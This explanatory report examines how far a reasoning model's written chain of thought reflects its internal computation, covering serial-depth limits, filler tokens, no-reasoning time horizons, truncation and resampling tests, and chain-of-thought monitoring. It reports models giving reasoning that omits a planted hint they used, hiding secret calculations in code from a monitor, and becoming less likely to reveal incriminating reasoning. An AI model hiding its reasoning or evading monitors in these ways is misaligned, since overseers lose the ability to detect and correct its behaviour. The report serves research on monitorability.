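# What a language model's written reasoning and its style reveal about its internal computation

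## How a reasoning model produces its written reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a passage of working before it answers. This passage is also called a chain of thought, reasoning trace or internal monologue; this report uses *reasoning text* for all of these. The practice began in 2022 as a prompting technique. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and maths problems when users showed them worked examples or just asked them to "think step by step". In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of a line of models that developers train to write reasoning text without being asked.

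Because the text is mostly in ordinary language, people read it as a record of the model's thinking, and developers use it to check what their models are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety and warns that it may be fragile. How reliable the record is depends partly on how the model produces the text.

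### From a question to the next token

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, uses a small arithmetic problem as its sample: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462? Euclid's method solves it. Divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the remainder, and repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
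462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder above zero, 21, is the answer.

Suppose a model has written the first line as far as the plus sign. A program called a tokenizer splits all the text so far, including the question, into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In current models, this vocabulary often has more than a hundred thousand entries. For each token, the network looks up a list of numbers, typically thousands long. A stack of layers, usually several dozen, then transforms these lists one layer after another. The numbers the network computes at each layer for each token are its *activations*.

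Each layer does two things. Its attention step gives every position a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, so that the numbers at the plus sign come to depend on 1071, 2 and 462. Its feed-forward step then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the activations at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token i with score z_i receives

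p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Software outside the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as *sampling*, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If the network has got the division right, and if the tokenizer treats 147 as a single token, most of the probability lies on 147.

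The number 147 is not in the question. The network computed it within its layers, by multiplying and subtracting or doing something equivalent, and no text records how. Once 147 is in the text, the model can use it as ordinary input for the next line, and it can do the same with 21 for the line after. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares the text to a scratchpad where the model writes down intermediate results and receives them back as input, because a single step of computation takes it only so far.

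A reasoning model carries information forward through the tokens it writes and through attention, which gives later positions access to the activations at earlier ones. But in a standard network, information moves only upward through the layers, so a result that first emerges near the top can get back to the bottom only as a sampled token. However, Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that part of the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a looped design, which runs activations through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

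Sampling can also introduce errors. If the model samples 157 instead of 147, every later step receives the wrong number as input. A model that carried on with Euclid's method would divide 462 by 157 and eventually reach a greatest common divisor of 1. It might also recover, since the question still contains 1071 and 462.

### Looking inside the network

Several later arguments depend on comparing the text with the activations, and they use three concepts. An *internal representation* is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a fact, a plan or a degree of confidence, and that later computation uses. In the example, we would expect a pattern that stands for the remainder to be present just before the token 147 appears.

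A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a given property from a model's activations. They record the activations on many problems, label each recording (say, by whether the model's answer was correct), and test the classifier on problems that were not in its training data. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

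*Steering* tests whether a model uses a pattern in its activations. Researchers add a chosen direction, which is a list of numbers, to the activations while the model runs, and see how its behaviour changes. If adding the direction associated with doubt makes a model recheck its sums more often, that is evidence that the pattern helps cause rechecking, provided the addition is not so large that it merely disrupts the network.

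### Where the habit of writing comes from

What each layer computes depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while the model is in use. The leading developers keep most of their training methods secret, but training a reasoning model generally includes the following stages.

In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, much of it written by people, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text includes textbook solutions, forum arguments and lecture transcripts, so the network learns phrases people use when working things out, such as "let me check" and "wait", before anyone has trained it to reason.

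Fine-tuning on example reasoning keeps the same objective but applies it to a much smaller set of worked solutions, written by people or by other models. This stage teaches the model to put its working before its answer and to copy the tone of the examples. A phrase that is common in the examples becomes common in the output, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the computation.

*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* rewards a correct final result and places no direct demand on the wording of the reasoning text. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker compares each final answer with the right one, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. In its simplest form, the change to the weights is proportional to

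(R − b) × Σ_t ∇ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where R is the reward for one attempt, b is the average reward over attempts, the sum runs over every token x_t that the model wrote, and ∇ marks the direction in the weights that would make that token more likely. A single number thus grades the entire passage, reasoning text and answer alike.

For the divisor problem, the checker tests only whether the final answer is 21. Three clear lines of Euclid's algorithm and a page of garbled half-English get the same reward if both end in 21. Training can therefore change the wording in whatever way raises the score, and over a long run the wording may depart from ordinary human usage, a process known as language drift. The formula also doesn't reward an accurate account of the computation. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic who belonged to Anthropic's original reasoning-model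 team, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of reinforcement learning giving models an incentive to produce one were "not very high".

### Raw text, summary and answer

A reasoning model first samples a sequence of tokens, called the *raw reasoning text*, and then writes a final answer for the user. The "thinking" panel of a commercial chatbot usually shows a summary, which is a shorter, cleaner text that the developer's software derives from the raw reasoning text.

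OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows a reasoning summary beside the answer to a question about the capital of France. The summary runs to several sentences in the first person, including the thought that it "might be nice to add just a hint" of the city's charm, while the answer reads "The capital of France is Paris." The summary's chatty manner is poor evidence about the raw text, because a summariser chose the words, so anyone studying style needs the raw text. Anthropic states that a different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. Its guide labels even the lines of Euclid in its sample as a summary, and gives them in two versions, one clipped and one that opens with a full sentence.

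Outsiders mostly cannot get it from the leading commercial models:

- OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens, and developers must ask for a summary if they want one. That was the position in its guide in mid-2026, when GPT-5.5 was the main model, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, still treats exact reasoning traces as something to protect. (Distillation means training one model on the output of another.)
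- Anthropic's guide, in its November 2026 version, offers no setting that returns the raw text. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, even the summary is off by default, and a request that tries to draw the internal reasoning out into the answer may meet with a refusal. This is a change of policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning text, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).
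- Google outputs only what it calls thought summaries through its programming interface, according to a guide that in September 2026 covered models up to Gemini 3.8.
- Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the exception. Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 can read every token, and record the activations as well. The same holds for gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight model; in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user notes that it offers full access.

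Customers of the closed models are told how long the hidden reasoning is, since they pay for it. In one sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which leaves 162 for everything the user sees. The companies that develop these models can read the hidden reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring inside the company that covers GPT-6 Astra's full chain of thought.

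Even specialists blur the distinction between a model's chain of thought and a summary of it. OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought behind its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. Two human experts had produced the summary with the help of another OpenAI model. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought.

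The secrecy also limits the evidence, because independent researchers who want both raw text and activations have to work on open-weight models, often small ones. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all acknowledged that negative findings on such models may not apply to the newest commercial systems. What the public knows about those systems depends largely on what their developers choose to report.

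### Four questions in one

Bubeck holds that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls the same text "mumblings" and compares it to muttering to oneself to jog the memory, where the choice of words hardly matters. The question "does the text show the model's thinking?" is hard to settle partly because it combines several questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another.

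An *edit test* checks whether the written reasoning affects the answer. In the divisor problem, an experimenter can stop the model after the first line, change 147 to 157, and let it continue. A final answer of 1 would mean that the model used the altered line. A final answer of 21 would mean that it either corrected the change or got the answer some other way. The test is possible because the model takes in its own text as input. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, states that a restarted model cannot distinguish altered reasoning from its own. That may be slightly too strong, because an improbable token could still leave a trace in the activations even though nothing in the input marks it as edited.

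*Faithfulness* is how accurately the reasoning text reports what produced the answer. Researchers usually test it with a *hint test*, in which they plant a clue in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the clue when the model used it. Amii, like much of the literature, treats both edit tests and hint tests as tests of faithfulness, but they measure different things, since a passage can influence the answer and still omit what led the model towards that answer.

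The style of a model's written reasoning may not reflect its internal state. When a model writes "Wait" in the middle of a calculation, its confidence may have dropped, or it may be repeating a habit from its training examples. To tell which, researchers need to compare the text with the model's activations, for instance by using a probe for confidence.

*Legibility* is how well a reader, human or machine, can follow the reasoning text. It depends on both the text and the reader. Euclid's three lines, for example, are clear only to someone who knows the method.

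Safety researchers often also care about *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour from the available evidence, including its reasoning text. This is a weaker requirement than full faithfulness, because a passage can misreport half of its steps and still reveal that the model is about to cheat. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that monitors with access to the reasoning text did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning text.

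An example from Anthropic's hint tests shows that written reasoning can be legible but unfaithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers added made-up metadata to the prompt that gave the answer as C, the model switched to C. Its reasoning text argued for C without mentioning the metadata. The argument is easy to follow, but it omits the one thing that changed the answer. The hint test doesn't show whether the written argument helped produce the new answer or merely accompanied a choice that the hint had already settled. To find that out, someone would have to edit the argument and run the model again.

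## How much of the computation passes through the text

Reasoning text contains a tiny fraction of what a network computes, but a model cannot complete a long enough chain of calculations without writing something down. Both facts follow from the design of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models.

### What a token can carry

Take a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so a single token carries at most

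log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits.

Now take a network that has, for each token at each layer, a list of 8,192 activations, with 16 bits for each number. The nominal capacity of one such list is

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits,

about 7,400 times as much. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on reasoning in chess, describes written reasoning as a repeated collapse from the larger quantity to the smaller. At every step the model has to reduce its internal state to one token and read that token back as ordinary text before it can act on it.

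The ratio exaggerates the difference, because 131,072 bits is only an upper bound on what the list could hold. Most of the possible lists never occur, small changes to the numbers usually don't change the output, and later layers respond to only some patterns in the list. The activations are also a fixed function of the text so far, so anyone with the weights, the tokens and enough hardware can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. In the strict sense of information theory, they add nothing to the text, but they do contain results the network has already computed, such as the answer to a division.

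The figure for the token is also an upper bound. A token to which the model gave probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. In the divisor problem, if the network puts 95% of the probability on 147, writing 147 conveys only about 0.07 bits. Writing it may still be what allows the model to finish the problem, because it puts the result in the text, where later steps can use it.

### Why long calculations need written steps

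Information reaches later positions in the text by two routes, sampled tokens and attention, and attention can carry far more data. For every earlier token, the software keeps numbers derived from the activations at each layer in the key–value cache, and these numbers don't appear in the text. With 80 layers, the activations for one token have a nominal capacity of about 10.5 million bits, although real systems store them in a more compact form.

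But attention, like everything else within the network, moves information only upward. Write h(t, l) for the activations at position t after layer l. Then

h(t, l) = F_l( h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1) ),

where F_l is the calculation that layer l performs. Each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, at the same position or at earlier ones. If the network completes a result at layer 60 of one position, later positions can use it from layer 61 upward, but it can reach layer 5 only by way of a sampled token.

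This puts a limit on serial depth, the number of steps that a model can perform one after another when each step needs the result of the one before. Call whatever a single layer can do one step, and let the network have L layers. Each step in the chain climbs at least one layer, and moving to a later position through attention also costs a layer. Without any written reasoning, the longest possible chain is therefore L steps, however long the prompt is. Every token that the model writes before its answer allows L more. With n such tokens, the limit is

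L × (n + 1),

and a chain of K dependent steps needs at least K/L − 1 written tokens, rounded up. A network with 80 layers needs at least 12 tokens for a chain of 1,000 steps.

Euclid's method is a chain of this kind, since each division uses the remainder from the last. It takes three divisions for 1,071 and 462, which a large model could plausibly do within its layers, but 19 for 10,946 and 6,765. If each division took five layers (an invented figure), the 19 divisions would need 95 layers, and a model with 80 would have to write at least one token before reaching the answer.

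The limit applies to the method a model uses, and a shorter method may exist for the same question. The numbers 10,946 and 6,765 are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence, and neighbours in that sequence never share a divisor greater than 1, so a model that recognised them could skip every division. Similarly, adding a thousand numbers one after another takes 999 steps, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, needs only ten rounds. This makes it hard to tell from a question alone how much text a model needs.

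### From necessary text to readable text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that a transformer has to use its reasoning text as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand this text. The paper calls this combination the externalized reasoning property and bases its case for reading models' reasoning on it.

The need for text follows from the architecture. The claim that the text will be readable is empirical, and rests on the habit models acquire in pretraining of using words as people do. The derivation doesn't require ordinary language, since any code would do as long as later layers could use it. The 12 tokens in the example above can carry at most 211 bits in total, far too little to describe 1,000 steps. The paper acknowledges that a model might give its tokens completely different meanings that nobody could decode.

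The argument still allows important reasoning to be missing from the text, because a hard task may include short chains of reasoning that fit inside the network. A model might need pages of text to write a program but only a few internal steps to decide to cheat on its tests. The text could then be a complete record of the programming but leave out the decision to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that harmless-looking reasoning could accompany different, hidden reasoning, and leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

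*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three problems: the text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can easily follow, or an observer may misjudge clear text. The paper treats missing information as the most acute problem, since a better reader cannot recover what is not there. The serial-depth argument helps only with that problem, and only for the part of the computation that is too long for the model to do internally.

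Models also write a lot of reasoning they do not need. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes between models needing to think out loud and merely tending to, and notes that researchers do not know how much each contributes to the cases in which reasoning text has exposed misbehaviour. A long passage therefore does not prove that the problem required one. Researchers can test directly what a model can do without written reasoning by removing it.

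### Filler tokens

Some experiments replace the reasoning with filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which are the same for every question and so contain nothing about the particular problem. The filler gives the network extra positions, each with its own pass through all the layers, and the position that produces the answer can use their results through attention. Filler therefore lets the network do more work in parallel but not carry out a longer chain of sequential steps, so the theory predicts that it will help most with problems that split into independent parts.

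Early results fitted this prediction. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues found that filler improved performance on such problems, but only in models trained with it. By 2025 Ryan Greenblatt had found that recent models could benefit without special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) recounts these findings and tests 13 models. Each model saw ten worked examples and then had to answer immediately, and the researchers compared its accuracy with and without filler.

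With counting tokens as filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on the nested arithmetic but only one on the multiplication. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B, two Chinese open-weight models, did not improve on either. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the largest difference, 30 points on the nested arithmetic. However, the researchers could not insert the filler themselves through that model's API, so the figure may partly reflect which responses were included in the comparison.

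Some of the gain from filler must have a source other than hidden reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B, which benefits from some kinds of filler, on a task that asked how many variables a piece of code assigns. A list of animal names helped more than a list of Fibonacci numbers. From layer 15 onwards, a probe on the activations over the animal names predicted the correct answer better than one on the Fibonacci numbers or one without filler. When the researchers copied activations at layers 0 to 30, out of 94, from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, they recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. These results suggest that the extra positions hold something useful, though the model may not use what the probe reads.

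In another test, however, Qwen3-235B kept its gain from filler on multiplication without worked examples even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The model therefore cannot have been working on the problem at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may instead change how attention is distributed, or that the shift in position matters. Filler can also lower accuracy. Lists of words reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs.

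The same researchers tested whether filler could help with a second, unannounced calculation. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" in place of a product whenever the product was odd. The model did so in 33.5% of the cases that called for it without filler and in 44.5% with filler, and its multiplication was no less accurate. The effect was real but modest, and the condition was easy to check. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so the model had to check only the last digit of each factor. Filler brought no significant gain on harder conditions, such as whether the product left a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

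Baherwani and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but neither this nor fine-tuning on examples produced an advantage that lasted in testing. Other methods may work better. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can learn to use filler in fixed memory blocks as a hidden workspace, which earlier researchers had found difficult. But in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, the gains from filler were small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning on the same problems.

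### How much models can do without text

Filler shows what extra positions add. To measure the whole of a model's reasoning without text, researchers often estimate a *time horizon*: the length of task, in terms of how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time when it has to answer immediately. They usually fit a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp( b × (ln t − ln h) )),

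where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h, the chance is exactly one half.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra in this way on mathematics competition problems before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a result of 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute cautioned that contamination might have inflated the figure, because Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training and recalled answers instead of working them out. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do far more than its predecessors when prevented from reasoning in text, including on tasks that demand an immediate number and so leave no room to move the working into the answer.

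A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without chain of thought), used 37 sets of tasks covering mathematics and other subjects. It arrived at a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate depends heavily on the method. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the tests could no longer show where it starts to fail. On the 31 sets with short answers, the fitted curve put the horizon at 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks, from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to 18.7 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead dropped the sets on which Astra's performance no longer varied, it fell to 9.2 minutes. The corresponding estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3.0 minutes, with a range from under a minute to about an hour.

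The horizon also depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. At 80% success, with the imaginary tasks included, it was only about a minute and a half.

The raw scores are easier to interpret than the horizon. All of these come from runs without reasoning text:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
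| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The researchers gave Astra a new instruction to answer instantly and sampled it once per question instead of eight times, but these changes are unlikely to explain differences of 40 or 50 points. The lookup task comes closest to testing serial depth directly, because the model has to follow a chain of references. Astra followed chains of up to ten without an error. Sudoku and KenKen, which people usually solve by long elimination, remained difficult.

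Among the task sets that still gave a usable estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from a record of another model's actions. These differences are a reason not to read "30 minutes" as half an hour of human-like thought inside the network. The figure measures how long the task takes a person, who may spend that time on arithmetic that a network does in a few layers, or on a search that a network cannot do internally at all.

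Filler raised Astra's scores further in some areas. On the competition problems, 100 counting tokens added 9.5 percentage points, 500 added 12.4, and 1,000 added 11.6. This levelling off is consistent with filler adding parallel computation but not sequential steps, though other explanations are possible. But on one numerical task about strategic deception, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

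Models still seem to need visible working to solve much longer problems. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then asked it to solve them secretly during a programming job and hide each answer in the code. Astra solved some, but a monitor with access to its reasoning text, actions and outputs detected the mathematics every time. This supports the view that solving problems of this size leaves recognisable working somewhere. Because the monitor also saw Astra's use of tools, the test does not establish that the reasoning text alone would have been enough to detect it.

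### Better prediction and deeper networks

Two developments can move more of the work inside. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied both at OpenAI. They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ),

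where N is the number of tokens in the test text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. One plausible reason for the link is that human writing often states a result without the working, so a network that predicts it well has had to learn to do some of the working internally. If that is right, the capacity for reasoning without text grows as a by-product of making models better, and no developer has to aim for it.

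Some changes of architecture had the same effect, according to Pachocki and colleagues. The most discussed is recurrent depth, the looped design that Kahn reported in part of GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that a network has 20 layers which it uses once and 30 which it uses r times. Its effective depth is then

D = 20 + 30 × r,

and D takes the place of L in the limit on serial depth. With a single pass D is 50, and a chain of 1,000 steps needs at least 19 written tokens. With four passes D is 140, and seven tokens are enough. Looping loosens the limit in this way but does not abolish it, as long as the number of passes is fixed.

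The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and the model may then need fewer intermediate tokens. He expects making a model larger to have the same effect. How much this matters depends on how many times the model passes through the reused layers. Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with up to 32 passes and ran it with up to 64. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that GPT-6 Astra uses three or four passes and assumes that it has somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4. On those assumptions, Astra's effective depth would be less than four times GPT-4's.

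In Coconut, a more radical design that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model's next input is its own final activations instead of a token. *The Weight of Silence* explains that such a vector doesn't have to represent a single word, so it can in principle represent several possible next steps at once. With k of these vectors, a network of L layers can perform a chain of L × (k + 1) steps without writing anything before the answer. The serial-depth argument therefore gives no reason to expect such a model to write any reasoning text.

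It is unclear how much looping explains Astra's results. In the system card's section on monitorability, OpenAI mentions "architectural changes" without describing them, and says they are not the particular cause of Astra's greater ability to change the wording of its reasoning on request. OpenAI reports that reasoning without text improved together with this ability, but does not rule out the architectural changes as the particular cause of that improvement. Its November study found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without text, so looping remains a possible contributor, alongside better pretraining.

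## Whether the written steps cause the answer

Edit tests compare a model's answers before and after a change to its reasoning text. If the answer changes more often than it would by chance, the edited part had some influence on it.

Because sampling is random, a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Suppose that answers differ on 12 of 100 problems when the researcher only reruns the model, and on 30 after an edit. The edit then accounts for a net 18 changes.

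After the edit, the researcher can make the model answer immediately, which shows what answer it can reach from the text so far, or let it keep writing. Further writing allows the effects of the edit to build up, but the model may also correct the edited text.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the edits that most later work builds on. Its main model was a chat model with 175 billion parameters that predated the first reasoning models. The model wrote about four sentences per question when prompted to think step by step about eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

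The simplest edit is truncation. The researcher cuts the text after each sentence in turn, demands an answer, and counts how often it differs from the answer after the full text. Here are invented results for two models on 100 problems, with four sentences of reasoning each:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, model A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Changed answers, model B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

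To get a single score, plot the share of changed answers against the fraction of the text kept and take the area under the line. (Lanham and colleagues plot unchanged answers, so they call the same quantity the area over the curve.) For model A the area is

1/4 × [ (0.60 + 0.50)/2 + (0.50 + 0.40)/2 + (0.40 + 0.10)/2 + (0.10 + 0)/2 ] = 0.325,

and for model B it is 0.04. A score of zero would mean that no cut ever changed an answer.

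The actual truncation scores ranged from 0.44 on algebra word problems to 0.02 on easy school science, where the model got 96% right with or without reasoning. The scores did not closely track how much reasoning improved accuracy. On some logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the score was the second highest, at 0.26. The reasoning must have changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as the reverse.

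For the second edit, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question asked what share of an imaginary people own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly answered 7.2%. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and, since that was not among the options, chose 4.67%. The question still gave the right figure, but the model used the altered one. Scores for inserted mistakes ranged from 0.07 to 0.52 and were higher than those for truncation on every task, probably because a mistake leads towards a particular wrong answer, while truncation only removes text.

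In the paraphrasing test, another model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the new version. Accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost every task. This is evidence against the exact wording carrying information in a hidden code, but only for tasks where the reasoning affects the answer. On the easy science questions, almost any rewording would have left accuracy about the same.

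Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found that accuracy was no higher than with no reasoning at all. Baherwani and colleagues showed that some newer models do gain from filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a cruder version of this test, replacing the entire reasoning with three dots and scoring 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't.

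Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, reliance on the text fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues interpreted this as a decline in faithfulness, but a model may rely less on written steps when it can do the work internally. We should therefore expect these reliance scores to fall on any fixed set of questions as models improve.

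### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 recent models on up to six tasks by deleting single sentences. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. They combine the two as

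score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

If a model writes six sentences, two of which change the answer when removed and one of which is enough by itself, the score is 2/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.28.

Some of their results, in per cent, for judging whether a film review is positive and for school mathematics:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
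| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty's evidence does not fully support their conclusions that most models write "decorative" reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes it genuine. They edited the step-by-step answer that each model shows its user, then pasted the remaining sentences into a new prompt with the question. OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw reasoning text, so the test did not include it.

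The figures for o4-mini are also hard to believe. Each review is either positive or negative, so even guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time, and the prompt still contained the review. Given only one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini matched its original answer in 1.6% of cases. Shuffling the sentences without removing any changed 91% of its answers. It seems likely that many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could read. The researchers had already caught one error of this kind, in which a faulty program gave Claude Opus a necessity of about 73% on sorting news by topic. The corrected program gave 3.5%.

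The low scores have a different problem, redundancy. One review consisted of the words "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about it, all pointing to a negative verdict, so deleting any one of them made no difference. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy cannot explain such results. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, removing a step disrupts at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/k, and a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But if necessity is at most 1/k, a necessity of 0.1% means that k is *at most* 1,000. Two independent routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because removing any one step leaves a route intact.

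Deleting a sentence also leaves in place everything the model wrote with its help. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in three lines. If the second line is deleted, the answer, 21, still appears in the third, 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The second line also shows the remainder 21, so a model missing only the third needs just one easy division to confirm the answer. By this measure no single line is necessary, even for a model that could not have reached 21 without writing them. This may be what happened with Kimi-K2.5, which got 2% of the maths problems right without written steps and 96% with them, but hardly ever changed its answer when one step was missing. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and infer that the particular steps are interchangeable.

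The same caution applies to a 2025 paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine, the paper found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open models wrote for maths questions had minimal effect on the answer, and that removing half of the steps barely hurt performance.

A better-controlled part of Basu and Chakraborty's study used invented reviews. Claude Opus had a necessity of 3% when each review had one clear cue and 35% when the cues conflicted, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, so a sentence matters more when the others do not all support the same answer.

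A sentence that states the answer counts as sufficient even if it explains nothing, so *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) checks each step separately for such shortcuts. It also samples five completions instead of one and sets the threshold for sufficiency at 0.8.

### Running the reasoning again from a chosen sentence

Resampling avoids the problem of leftover text by throwing away everything after the edit. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let a model finish its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something else there. They dropped replacements that meant nearly the same as the original. A sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of final answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

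importance = Σ_a p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

where p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose that 80% of runs reach the right answer with the sentence and 40% without it, and that all the others reach the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the sentence made no difference, it would be zero.

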